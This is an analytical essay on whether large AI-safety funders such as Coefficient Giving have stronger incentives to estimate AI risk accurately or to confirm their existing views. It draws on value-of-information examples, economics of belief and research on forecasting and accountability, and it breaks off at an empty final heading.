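# Does a philanthropist's need for accurate AI risk estimates offset the pressure to confirm them?

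## Why would a funder want to hear that AI risk is lower than it thought?

Philanthropists use "AI risk" to mean the danger that advanced artificial intelligence will do harm on the scale of a whole civilisation. People might lose control of AI systems, or whoever controls the strongest systems might gain power that nobody can check. A few wealthy donors fund much of the independent research on these dangers because they estimate that the risk is large enough to deserve money that could otherwise go to fighting malaria or helping farm animals. If their estimate is too high, some of that money would have done more good elsewhere, so they have reason to welcome evidence that AI is less dangerous than they thought. They also have reasons to dislike such evidence, because they have spent years and large sums acting on the opposite view and have stated it publicly.

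### The funders and their money

The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the foundation's assets at about $10 billion in late 2025 and Moskovitz's personal fortune at another $11 billion. Other donors are joining them, and supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

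Coefficient Giving's AI budget has grown fast. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation that Geoffrey Irving leads.

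Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives on a smaller scale, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often estimates, lists 89 grants worth about $35 million from the fund in 2025 and a plan to give $20–40 million in 2026. Tallinn's priorities in the bulletin include speed limits and off-switches for AI, which make sense only for someone who already thinks AI is a serious threat. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes both Moskovitz and Tallinn as funders of research into whether advanced systems could threaten humanity, which makes the question sound more open than Tallinn's priorities suggest.

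The FTX Future Fund, financed by wealth from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly another large donor. Its team resigned in November 2022, when FTX filed for bankruptcy.

### The argument from accuracy

An expected-impact funder compares causes and allocates money by the estimated good done per dollar. Coefficient Giving is the clearest example. Tuna told Forbes India that she chooses causes by their importance (how many people a problem affects), neglectedness (how many others are working on it) and tractability (whether philanthropy can make real progress). In global health, a grant meets the bar if each dollar creates as much value as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year. In Coefficient Giving's letter, Berger describes the general rule as "marginalist". An additional dollar should do about the same amount of good in any of the organisation's funds, and if it would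 do more in one, the organisation should move money there until the returns are equal. He adds that the organisation applies the rule within causes and only sometimes across them.

Nobody can measure the good done by a grant against AI risk in the way that one can count deaths from malaria. A simple version of the estimate multiplies three numbers:

good per dollar = chance of catastrophe × share of that chance that one more dollar removes × harm the catastrophe would do

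In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger describes the original case for AI grants as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". The value of a grant therefore depends heavily on that probability. Nick Beckstead, then at the Future Fund, put it at 15% in 2022. He meant the chance that humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future through loss of control, if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI able to replace human labour in nearly all jobs) arrives by 2070. Suppose that at 15% an AI grant does three times as much good as the same sum spent on bed nets. If the true chance is 5% and nothing else changes, the two do equal good, and below 5% the bed nets do more.

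The argument that such a funder should want the truth has four steps.

1. The funder cares about how much good its money does.
2. How much good a grant against AI risk does depends on how large the risk really is, and on what kind of failure would bring it about.
3. A false estimate therefore sends money to the wrong place: too much to AI if the estimate is too high, too little if it is too low, and to the wrong projects if the funder has misunderstood the danger.
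4. So the funder has a reason to want the true estimate, even where the truth counts against its present work.

A funder would want to hear this because it needs accurate estimates to decide how to spend its money. The Future Fund made this argument about itself. Beckstead wrote that it was really possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", that the fund should be even more focused on AI, or that it was broadly right about AI but working on the wrong parts of the problem. He and his colleagues wanted to know quickly, because the answer would change how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. Only the first possibility implies a low risk estimate. A high estimate can be just as unwelcome if accepting it would count against the funder's current programme or strategy, for example by implying that the danger will arrive before its ten-year research programmes have produced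 anything.

Coefficient Giving has other large uses for its money. In August 2026 it announced the largest grant in its history, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which the charity evaluator GiveWell paid $64 million (Coefficient Giving 2026). The commitments announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026) brought Coefficient Giving's total for GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. An inflated estimate of AI risk can take money from programmes like these, though less directly while every budget is growing. Berger wrote in March 2026 that his organisation still faced some zero-sum decisions between causes, but also that growth called for more attention to ambitious goals and less to marginal trade-offs. The argument is weaker for Tallinn's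 fund. Most of its grants already go to reducing existential risk from AI, so it has fewer other causes to move money to if it estimates the risk to be low.

A commercial sponsor, by contrast, profits from one particular published finding. A company that pays for a trial of its own drug may want to know the drug's faults privately, but it sells more if the trial finds that the drug works. Coefficient Giving has no product whose sales rise with fear of AI, and its donors have tried to remove the financial interests they did have. Moskovitz invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million by November, into a non-profit vehicle to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", in Tuna's words. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*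 (2026), Coefficient Giving will now hand over any equity it receives from for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, so that by default neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in companies it funds. The separation is incomplete because any return on the older Anthropic stake goes back into the couple's philanthropy, so their giving can still grow with the company's value.

Newer donors make the contrast even less clear, because their wealth is in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026 to health, AI safety and other causes, and its wealth is a 26% stake in OpenAI worth around $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published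 by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, valued those pledges at $37.8 billion combined, at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation. Anthropic itself has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

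It is less clear whether this money favors high or low estimates of risk. Strict regulation would probably hurt the companies, so a donor who holds their shares has a financial reason to prefer low estimates. But talk of AI powerful enough to be dangerous can make the product look valuable. Either way, the donor resembles the drug company more than Good Ventures does, but lacks the drug company's simple interest in a single result.

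### The argument from identity, spending and reputation

A funder with no shares at stake can still have something to lose from a low estimate of AI risk. Confirmation pressure is anything that makes a funder, its staff or its grantees worse off for concluding that the funder's existing view is wrong.

A lower risk estimate would be unwelcome partly because it would threaten the funder's identity. The message of Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to found new AI safety organisations, is "The world is not ready." The bulletin counts 70 staff at Coefficient Giving who work on AI safety, and many of them presumably took the job because they believed something similar. A much lower estimate would imply that their work matters less than they thought. It would also imply that past grants did less good than the funder supposed, which is uncomfortable for whoever approved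 them.

A lower estimate would also threaten the funder's reputation. Berger's letter lists the AI grants that began in 2015, "seven years before the launch of ChatGPT", among the achievements that make him "enormously proud", and he told Smith that the early bets "look quite prescient". They would look much less prescient if the danger turned out to be small. Smith also notes that the organisation's ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, have made it a target for people in the industry who think safety fears are overstated. Publishing a lower estimate would concede part of those critics' argument. The Future Fund's staff saw this difficulty in their own case. Beckstead wrote that outsiders could reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the area would admit it if that had been a mistake.

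The pressure to confirm a funder's estimate of AI risk varies, even within one organisation. Coefficient Giving also employs people who work on malaria, farm animals and housing, and their causes stand to gain if the estimate falls. Berger spent most of his time there on global health and wellbeing, and was at first sceptical that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. A foundation with a single cause has no staff working on other causes that would gain from a lower estimate.

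Discussions of funders' motives often confuse wanting accuracy, having an incentive for it and achieving it. The four-step argument shows that a funder who wants to do good has a reason to want a true estimate, but not that a false one has consequences for the funder or the person who made it. A drug company that misjudges its market loses sales, but when a foundation overrates AI risk, the loss falls on people who would have received bed nets, and they never find out. A grantmaker may therefore sincerely want the truth while her career depends on other things.

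Even a funder with both the wish and the incentive to be accurate can get the answer wrong, because the question is hard and needs people who can work on it. Three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving researchers on AI strategy, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, left in 2025, and Berger called rebuilding such a team only "a potential priority" for the following year. Berger also wrote that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had. His error ran against his organisation's AI programme, and misjudgement explains it about as well as any theory of motives. A thoroughly biased funder can also be right, if the facts happen to match its bias.

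### What would count as evidence

Outsiders cannot observe what a funder wants, so they have to infer it from what the funder does. These actions can be roughly ranked by how much the funder gives up to take them.

1. Inviting criticism. The funder announces that it welcomes disagreement. This costs a few sentences on a web page.
2. Paying for criticism. The funder buys a commissioned critique, meaning criticism of its own view through a review, a contest or a grant. The money is real but small beside the budget, and the funder can still ignore what it bought.
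3. Letting outsiders judge the criticism. People whom the funder does not control decide whether the critic has a point, and they may embarrass the funder in public.
4. Publishing a changed estimate. The funder states in writing that its earlier number was wrong, and its opponents can quote the statement for years.
5. Moving money. The funder cuts or redirects grants. Grantees lose income, staff lose programmes, and the decision is hard to reverse.

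The Future Fund's prize contest of 2022 combined the first three.

Easy gestures such as inviting criticism are weak evidence that a funder wants accuracy, because a funder that cared only about looking open would make them too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts with a credence (a degree of belief stated as a probability) of 50% that a funder wants accuracy, and thinks the alternative is that it only wants to seem open-minded. If 95% of truth-seeking funders invite criticism and 90% of image-conscious ones do, seeing the invitation should raise the observer's credence to about 51%. Now suppose that, faced with a strong argument against its programme, a truth-seeking funder moves money half the time and an image-conscious one does so 5% of the time. Seeing the money move should raise the credence from 50% to about 91%. The strength of the evidence depends on the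 ratio between the two probabilities, and a demanding act is stronger evidence because it deters funders that only want to look open. Paying for criticism is slightly better evidence than inviting it, but a prize of a few hundred thousand dollars is cheap publicity for an organisation that can commit $352 million in a month.

A change of estimate or budget is strong evidence that a funder wants accuracy only when it goes against the funder's earlier commitments. Coefficient Giving's recent expansion of its AI grants may be a sound response to rapid progress in AI, but a funder attached to its own thesis would have expanded too. Budgets also change for reasons unrelated to risk estimates. The Future Fund stopped paying for AI work because FTX collapsed, and Coefficient Giving made its record grant for bed nets in a year when it was also spending far more on AI. A funder that never cuts its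 AI programme may never have met a good argument for doing so, and one would have to look at the criticism it received before treating the unchanged budget as a sign of bias.

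## How strong is a funder's incentive to get the estimate right?

A funder trying to maximize its expected impact has a reason to want an accurate estimate of AI risk. The strength of that reason depends on what the funder would do differently if it knew the true risk. Economists use the term "value of information" for how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning a fact before deciding. For a large funder, that value can range from nothing to millions of dollars. Even when it is large, the funder may feel little pressure to be accurate.

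### What a better estimate is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has $100 million and must give all of it either to AI safety or to other causes. Giving it to AI safety does 150 units of good if the risk of catastrophe is 15%, and 10 units if the risk is 1%. Giving it to other causes does 50 units either way. The funder thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is 15% and a 20% chance that it is 1%.

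| What the funder does | Good done if the risk is 15% | Good done if the risk is 1% | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds AI without further study | 150 | 10 | 122 |
| Funds other causes without further study | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Learns the true risk, then chooses | 150 | 50 | 130 |

Funding AI immediately yields 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 10 = 122 expected units. A funder that first learned which case was true would fund AI in the high case and other causes in the low case, which yields 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 50 = 130 expected units. The information is therefore worth 8 units. Other causes produce 50 units per $100 million, so 8 units would cost $16 million there, and the funder should be willing to pay up to that much for a certain answer.

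Now suppose that the low figure is 6% instead of 1%, and that at 6% the money does 60 units of good on AI. AI grants still beat the 50 units available elsewhere, so the funder would spend its money the same way whichever figure were true, and learning which one is true is worth nothing. The funder could believe the risk was two and a half times its true size without losing anything. The best choice changes at a risk of 5%, as in the earlier comparison with bed nets, so accuracy matters in this example only if the true risk might be on the other side of that threshold from the estimate.

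A confident funder also has less reason to check. If its credence in the high figure is 99%, the same certain answer is worth only 0.4 units, or $800,000. The funder must use its own credence in this calculation, so overconfidence makes it undervalue research. If the evidence supports only 80%, a funder that is 99% sure will refuse to pay $1 million for an answer worth $16 million.

Nobody can give a funder a certain answer about AI risk, and an uncertain one is worth much less. Suppose the funder hires a panel of experts who report the right figure 90% of the time, whichever figure is right. If they report 1%, the funder's credence in the 15% figure should fall from 80% to about 31%. At 31%, AI grants still do about 53 expected units of good, slightly more than other causes, so the funder should keep making them and the money spent on the panel was wasted. A panel that was right 95% of the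 time would be worth about $7 million, because its low report would reduce the credence to 17% and the funder would switch to other causes. A funder who commissions a review, receives a low figure and changes nothing could therefore be reasoning correctly, though an outsider might suspect bias. Delay also matters. In this example, if waiting for the answer reduces the good the money can do by more than about 6%, it cancels the whole gain from knowing the truth.

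The threshold is sharp only because the funder puts all its money into one cause. In practice, the best AI grants do more good than the hundredth best, and a funder that follows Berger's marginalist rule splits its money between causes. Suppose that the good done in each cause grows with the square root of its budget, so that four times the money does twice the good, and that $100 million achieves as much in each cause as assumed earlier. The best AI budget is then $90 million if the risk is 15%, $85 million if it is 12%, $59 million if it is 6% and $4 million if it is 1%. On learning that the risk is 6% instead of 15%, this funder would cut its AI budget by $31 million, while the all-or-nothing funder would change nothing.

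Small errors still do little harm. A funder that spends $90 million on AI when the true risk is 12% loses about 0.3% of the good it could have done. If the true risk is 6% it loses 7%, and if the true risk is 1% it loses half. Diminishing returns therefore give a funder some reason to adjust its budget to fairly small changes in the estimate, but a strong incentive only to avoid being wrong by a factor of several.

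Some of the most valuable information changes which AI work a funder should support without changing whether AI deserves money. The overall risk could stay at 15% while the funder learns that AGI is likely in three years rather than twenty, which would make a grant for doctoral students look worse and emergency planning look better. The funder could also learn that the main danger is a small group using AI to seize power, and that research on keeping AI systems under human control addresses the wrong problem. Such findings matter most to a funder like Tallinn, who gives mainly to AI safety. The Future Fund showed which changes mattered to it by publishing the probabilities that would have changed its plans.

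### Who pays when the estimate is wrong

An insurance company that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Suppose it insures 10,000 houses for $100,000 each and believes that 1% of them will flood in a year, when 3% will. It sets its premiums to cover $10 million in claims and receives $30 million in claims. Within a few years it corrects its prices or goes bankrupt. A foundation that overestimates AI risk threefold doesn't bear the loss itself, because the loss falls on the people whom a better grant would have helped.

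The economist Bryan Caplan bases his theory of belief on this gap between the harm an error does to the person who makes it and the harm it does to everyone. Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, modelled irrationality as something people consume like any other good, and argued that it flourishes in politics and religion because mistakes there do the believer almost no harm. Caplan explains more fully in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* that people find some beliefs more comforting or flattering than others, and indulge those beliefs more when they lose little by doing so. A voter's expected loss from a false belief about a policy is p × D, where D is how much worse off the wrong policy would leave the voter and p is the chance that a single vote decides the result. If D is $10,000 and p is one in ten million, the expected loss is a tenth of a cent.

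Caplan calls this "rational irrationality". He thinks people believe what feels best by default, rather than seeing the truth and then rejecting it, and that their rationality stays on "standby" until a mistake would have serious consequences for them. Offering to bet on a confident claim is often enough to activate it. His most striking example is Stalin, who let the antigeneticist Trofim Lysenko ruin Soviet biology on ideological grounds but shielded physicists from similar attacks. Lavrentiy Beria, the political head of the Soviet atomic project, once asked its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, whether relativity and quantum mechanics conflicted with materialism. Kurchatov replied that if the Soviet Union rejected them, it would have to reject the bomb too.

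Unlike a voter, a large funder decides where its own money goes, so p is close to 1. If it cares only about its own comfort and standing, D is still close to zero, and Caplan's theory predicts that it will believe whatever suits it. But if it is sincerely altruistic, it also counts other people's losses, so D includes all the good that a misdirected grant failed to do. With p close to 1, the loss from an error is then very large under Caplan's formula. This is a reason to trust the beliefs of a large and sincere funder more than those of an equally sincere voter, whose ballot almost never decides the outcome.

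This reply works less well for the people inside a foundation. Caplan gives the example of a hiring committee. Each member has only a slight influence on the choice, so a member who judges badly hurts the whole committee far more than herself. Similarly, an employee who persuades herself that AI risk is high shifts the foundation's budget only slightly, and the belief may make her job more meaningful and her colleagues friendlier.

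Stronger incentives might also do little to improve the estimate. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments and found that paying people for good performance most often had no effect on their average performance. Caplan discusses this review and answers that most experiments last a few hours, while people acquire expertise over years and would not bother without a reward. That is a fair answer for engineering or medicine, but nobody has had years of practice with feedback at estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Estimating that probability is also a hard problem, and Caplan reports the common finding that incentives help with easy problems and can hurt performance on hard ones.

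The economist Paul Niehaus questions whether altruists care about outcomes in the way the reply requires. Niehaus (2020), in *A theory of good intentions*, models a donor who gets satisfaction from believing that he has done good. The donor's payoff has two parts:

payoff = u(d) + the expected value of v(d, θ), according to the donor's own final beliefs

Here d is the donor's decision, u(d) is what it means for him personally, θ is the unknown fact that determines how well the gift works, and v is the satisfaction he takes in the result. He believes the most pleasant possibility that the evidence doesn't rule out. For example, someone who sponsors a child abroad can keep thinking the child is doing well at school until a letter arrives with bad news.

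This donor never gains from feedback after the gift, because feedback can only take pleasant beliefs away from him. Before the gift, he wants to know what he would eventually find out anyway, to guard against disappointment, but would rather not know anything he would otherwise never find out.

In the invented example, this donor would give the $100 million to AI and enjoy 150 units of imagined good as long as nobody had ruled out the high figure, however unlikely it was. If he had to learn the truth first, he could expect only 130, so the information that was worth 8 units to the outcome-focused funder would leave him 20 units worse off. Niehaus observes that such a donor may prefer a new and untested approach because nobody has yet ruled out very high returns. Preventing an AI catastrophe fits that description better than almost any other cause.

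In Niehaus's theory, wishful thinking can raise or lower a donor's estimate of the risk, depending on what the donor wants. A donor who only wants people to be well off would like to believe that AI is safe, because then nobody needs help, whereas one who wants to have made a difference would like to believe that the danger is great and that his grants reduce it. Niehaus calls the second kind an impact philanthropist, and an expected-impact funder looks more like that. Such a funder is therefore in danger of overestimating the risk, unless its staff mainly want to be reassured that AI is safe.

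Niehaus also explains why people with no selfish motive might keep quiet about an ineffective programme. He splits the effect of honest information into a gain from directing gifts better and a loss from discouraging donors, who give less once they know how little their gifts achieve. Someone who expects the loss to exceed the gain will see silence as the kinder choice. The argument is weaker for a donor who has already decided how much to give and only needs to decide where.

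Lant Pritchett, a development economist who worked at the World Bank, argued in *It pays to be ignorant* (2002) that advocates of a public programme invest too little in finding out whether it works, because a credible estimate may weaken their case for a budget. A blogger's *fourth summary and commentary on the essays in Reinventing Foreign Aid* (2009) describes his model in more detail. An advocate has to win over committed supporters, a general public with moderate standards, and "hard-headed economists" who accept only rigorous trials. If the programme works extremely well, as vaccination does, a rigorous trial helps her persuade all three groups. If it works only moderately well, she raises more money by running a pilot and advertising it.

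Pritchett's argument applies to a foundation whenever somebody there has to compete for money. The head of an AI programme acts as an advocate when she asks for a larger share of the budget, and so does Coefficient Giving when it raises money from outside donors. If a risk estimate falls, its two main donors can hear this privately and move their money to malaria, but a new donor who came for the AI work might leave. The need for accuracy therefore weakens as a funder relies more on outside donors.

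### Do donors look for information about effectiveness?

Most ordinary donors do not look into how effective charities are. Niehaus cites a survey in which only 3% of American donors said they had done any research comparing charities' effectiveness. The Hewlett Foundation ended a $12 million effort to promote evidence-based giving after concluding that most donors "aren't even looking" for the evidence. This doesn't prove that donors avoid the truth, because an hour of research isn't worth the time for someone who gives $50.

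Experiments can test whether people seek information about impact when it is easy to get. In *Making an impact?*, Metzger and Günther (2019) let laboratory participants ask for information before donating to an international charity. Participants showed less interest in the impact of their donation than in the charity's administrative costs or in who would receive the money. Metzger and Günther concluded that donors either did not understand the impact information, did not trust it or did not care about it. In an earlier version of the paper, Metzger and Günther (2015) reported that exact information about impact made no significant difference to the average donation, while information about recipients and administrative costs did. People gave more when they could choose a type of recipient they preferred, and less to charities with high overheads.

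Donors can also look up information without using it. *An Experimental Examination of US Individual Donors’ Information Needs and Use* describes an online experiment in which American donors looked up how much charities spent on programmes and on fundraising, but their donations were not significantly related to what they found.

*Outsourcing Cost of Impact Data Could Mean 13 Percent More Bang*, a Nonprofit Quarterly article by one of the researchers, describes a 2023 experiment in which people chose more effective charities when someone else paid for the research. Nearly 2,000 American adults each chose one of ten hypothetical life-saving charities, and a fictitious partner would support the same one. Before choosing, participants could buy figures on each charity's impact per dollar. About half the time they had to pay from their own budget, and otherwise they could charge the partner.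 The charity received whatever was left of the two budgets, so the research cost it the same amount either way. When the partner paid, the average impact of the donations was about 13% higher. Participants seem to have disliked spending their own gift on research, even though charging the partner cost the charity just as much. The donations were hypothetical, and the author says it is unclear how well the result carries over to real ones.

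A field experiment gives some reason to expect better of large donors. For *The Effect of Effectiveness* (2014), Karlan and Wood worked with the charity Freedom from Hunger, which added scientific evidence about its impact to some of its fundraising letters. According to *The effect of effectiveness information on charitable giving*, an online post that quotes the study, the evidence made no difference overall, but people who had previously made large gifts became more likely to give, while small donors gave less. Karlan and Wood had predicted this pattern on the theory that large donors give out of concern for results and small donors give for the pleasure of giving.

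The participants in these experiments all spent small or imaginary sums and had no research staff. A funder that employs analysts to compare causes has already shown more interest in effectiveness than nearly all of them. The experiments are relevant here mainly because they show that someone who wants to do good doesn't necessarily want accurate information. They didn't test how donors respond to evidence against a cause they have already supported for ten years.

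### What funders learn from scoring their own forecasts

An insurer learns from its claims whether its estimates were right. A funder can do something similar by recording forecasts and checking them later, as Open Philanthropy began doing about a decade ago. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, Muehlhauser (2016) explained that its grants depended on subjective judgements and that its AI grants relied on "speculative forecasts about the much longer term". He also warned that in many fields people have stronger incentives to appear confident or show loyalty to a group than to be accurate. The organisation paid for software that trains people in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and encouraged staff to attach forecasts to their grants.

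*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022 and had scored 743 of them as true or false. Their mean Brier score was 0.217. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the forecasts, so a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A perfect score is 0. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is only modestly worse than Open Philanthropy's result.

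The staff's calibration was reasonably good. Its clearest failure was that events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight such forecasts. They were much worse at resolution, which means giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. They scored 0.037 for resolution, where the best possible score was 0.25. A grantmaker needs resolution to tell a good grant from a bad one. Prieto relayed Muehlhauser's explanation that calibration comes from knowing one's limits, while resolution takes research, and staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes.

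The person who wrote a forecast usually also scored it, which Prieto acknowledged could bias the results. For AI risk, the choice of questions is a more serious limitation. Staff predicted whether a grantee would hire analysts within three months, whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, or whether an expert it trusted would think the work "very good" after two years. A funder could be badly wrong about the danger of AI and still predict all of these accurately, since a trusted expert may share its mistake.

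GiveWell found a similar pattern in causes where results are easier to measure. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reviews the 198 forecasts that had resolved out of 660 that GiveWell's researchers made between 2021 and 2023. Their probabilities were somewhat too extreme. Events they considered unlikely happened more often than they expected, and those they considered likely happened less often. In the 10–20% range, for instance, the average forecast was 17%, but 25% of the events happened.

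GiveWell's researchers were also too optimistic about how quickly things would get done, including their own work. In January 2022 they gave a 60% chance that their estimate of the cost-effectiveness of a water-treatment programme using chlorine dispensers would reach a certain level by April 2023. When April came, they could not score the forecast because they did not yet have enough data to update the estimate. Feedback on estimates of AI risk will take much longer to arrive.

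A funder may never get useful feedback on its estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Calibration can only be measured across many forecasts, and this event happens once or not at all. If it did happen, there might be nobody left to score the forecasts. Suppose the 15% and 1% figures from the invented example are estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2070, and 2070 passes safely. The 15% forecast would score 0.0225 and the 1% forecast 0.0001, both much better than 0.217. The safe outcome would hardly distinguish the two estimates, because it was 85% likely under one and 99% likely under the other. The funder that began with 80% credence in the higher figure should still have about 77% credence in it after more than forty years.

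A funder's grants make its forecast harder to judge. The grants are meant to prevent the catastrophe that the funder predicts, so if no catastrophe happens, the funder can say that its programme worked. GiveWell can deal with this problem in global health by comparing villages that received a programme with villages that did not, but a funder of AI safety research has no world without that research to use as a comparison.

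Funders can check some steps in the argument sooner, such as forecasts of when AI systems will reach a given ability. This kind of feedback prompted Berger's admission about his own forecasts. But a person can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will escape human control, so a good record on the first question should raise confidence in their answer to the second only somewhat.

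Past long-range forecasts might have helped if anyone had kept proper track of them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more, and commissioned a new study of old ones, but learned little. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected automation to advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer counts. Few forecasters had stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method, such as extending a trend, to compare their results with. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies had gone back to check the answers, so the forecasters had little incentive to get them right.

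The best study Muehlhauser found was by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had experts answer precise political and economic questions about events up to 25 years ahead. Their accuracy fell towards chance at around five years, although by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from others' descriptions of the study, and few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published in 2005. Muehlhauser was unsure how much the study applied to Open Philanthropy. Its staff had more training in calibration than Tetlock's experts, but they wrote their questions hastily. They often had no past cases to start from, and some of their forecasts concerned events that had never happened before. He admitted that their incentives for accuracy "may be weak", although this was partly offset because colleagues could see who had predicted what.

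In Niehaus's model, the lack of feedback also reduces a donor's wish to know the truth in advance, because a donor who will never learn it has no disappointment to guard against. Muehlhauser's response to the lack of feedback was to keep making long-range forecasts so that Open Philanthropy might eventually learn from them. The ten-year forecasts it made in 2019 will come due in 2029. His 2016 article mentions a 20-year forecast, due in 2036, that gave a 10% chance that a particular type of technology connected with the risks of advanced AI would exist by then.

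## Does wanting the truth overcome identity, past spending and reputation?

A funder of AI safety work usually wants its estimate of the risk to be right, but would also like it to justify what the funder has already done. Experiments show that people who try to be accurate think harder and make fewer careless mistakes. There is much less evidence that trying hard removes a bias towards a preferred answer. How much this matters depends on how strongly identity, past spending and reputation influence funders, and in which direction. Reputation, for instance, can make a very high estimate of AI risk as awkward for a funder as a very low one.

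### Trying to be accurate

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want to reach a particular answer. A doctor who examines a stranger's scan wants to know whether there is a tumour. If the scan is her own child's, she still wants to know, but she also badly wants there to be no tumour.

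Kunda reviewed many experiments in which accuracy goals improved people's reasoning. Researchers created these goals by telling participants, for example, that they would have to justify their judgements or that the judgements would affect somebody's life. These participants relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. They also estimated probabilities better, because they moved further from the number they started with. In one experiment, Philip Tetlock, whose long-range forecasting study Muehlhauser relied on, and a colleague named Kim asked participants to describe strangers based on the strangers' answers to a personality test. Participants who expected to justify their descriptions then predicted the strangers' other answers more accurately and with less overconfidence.

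Wanting to be accurate doesn't always help. According to Kunda, people must also have a better method available, recognise that it is better and be able to use it when they need it. Without one, extra effort can make the answer worse. Tetlock found that people who expected to justify a prediction about someone were more likely than others to make it less extreme after hearing irrelevant facts about that person. They gave the irrelevant facts more weight because they thought about them more carefully. The same error could affect a long and conscientious report on AI risk.

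Directional goals have limits too. In Kunda's account, people accept the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. Students who want to believe they will do well may remember their successes more easily than their failures, and may invent theories about why their personality suits academic work. They feel objective because they don't notice what they have failed to remember. But people often give up the conclusion they want when the evidence against it is strong enough.

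A funder's freedom to believe what it wants therefore depends on how much good evidence there is. If several large trials show that a health programme has no effect, its supporters will struggle to dismiss the results. Estimates of AI risk depend mostly on judgements about systems that nobody has built yet, and a capable analyst could write a respectable argument for 2% or 40%. Kunda's limit is weak here, both for funders who would like the danger to be large and for companies that would like it to be small.

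Kunda noted that participants in the accuracy experiments had no reason to prefer one answer to another. The experiments therefore didn't test what happens when someone wants both to be accurate and to reach a particular answer, as funders usually do. The wish to be accurate might overcome the preference, or it might lead funders to demand a better justification for the answer they already preferred, which a staff of skilled researchers could probably supply.

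### Having to answer to others

Most ways of making people explain their judgements to others don't improve those judgements, Tetlock told Government Executive (2017). He said accountability helps when people expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reached a similar conclusion in their 1999 review, and also stressed that people must know they will be accountable before they form an opinion.

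The timing of accountability matters a good deal. In one experiment that Kunda describes, participants read the evidence in a simulated murder trial and tended to give too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict made this mistake less. Telling participants after they had read the evidence, but before they reached a verdict, made no difference because they had already taken in the evidence carelessly.

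*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) examines how people respond when they expect to justify their views to others. People who know what their audience thinks, and have not committed themselves to a position, tend to move towards the audience's view because that takes the least effort. Uncommitted people who don't know what the audience thinks consider more sides of the question and try to anticipate objections. People who have already committed themselves to a position spend their effort defending it.

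An AI programme officer at Coefficient Giving is in a poor position by these standards. She answers to managers and donors whose views on AI she knows well, and she may have recommended dozens of grants that assume the risk is high. If her managers ask her to justify her estimate, she will probably agree with them or defend her record. An outside panel whose members had not stated their views would give her more reason to think critically, but only if she knew about it before she started the estimate. The funder could arrange this more easily for a new area than for an AI programme more than ten years old.

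Most of these experiments used students, but *Do the Right Thing* had professionals from several advertising agencies simulate a meeting about the text of an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. Advertising agencies have clients to please, but foundation staff also need the approval of a small number of people for their projects to go ahead.

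### Higher stakes and professional experience

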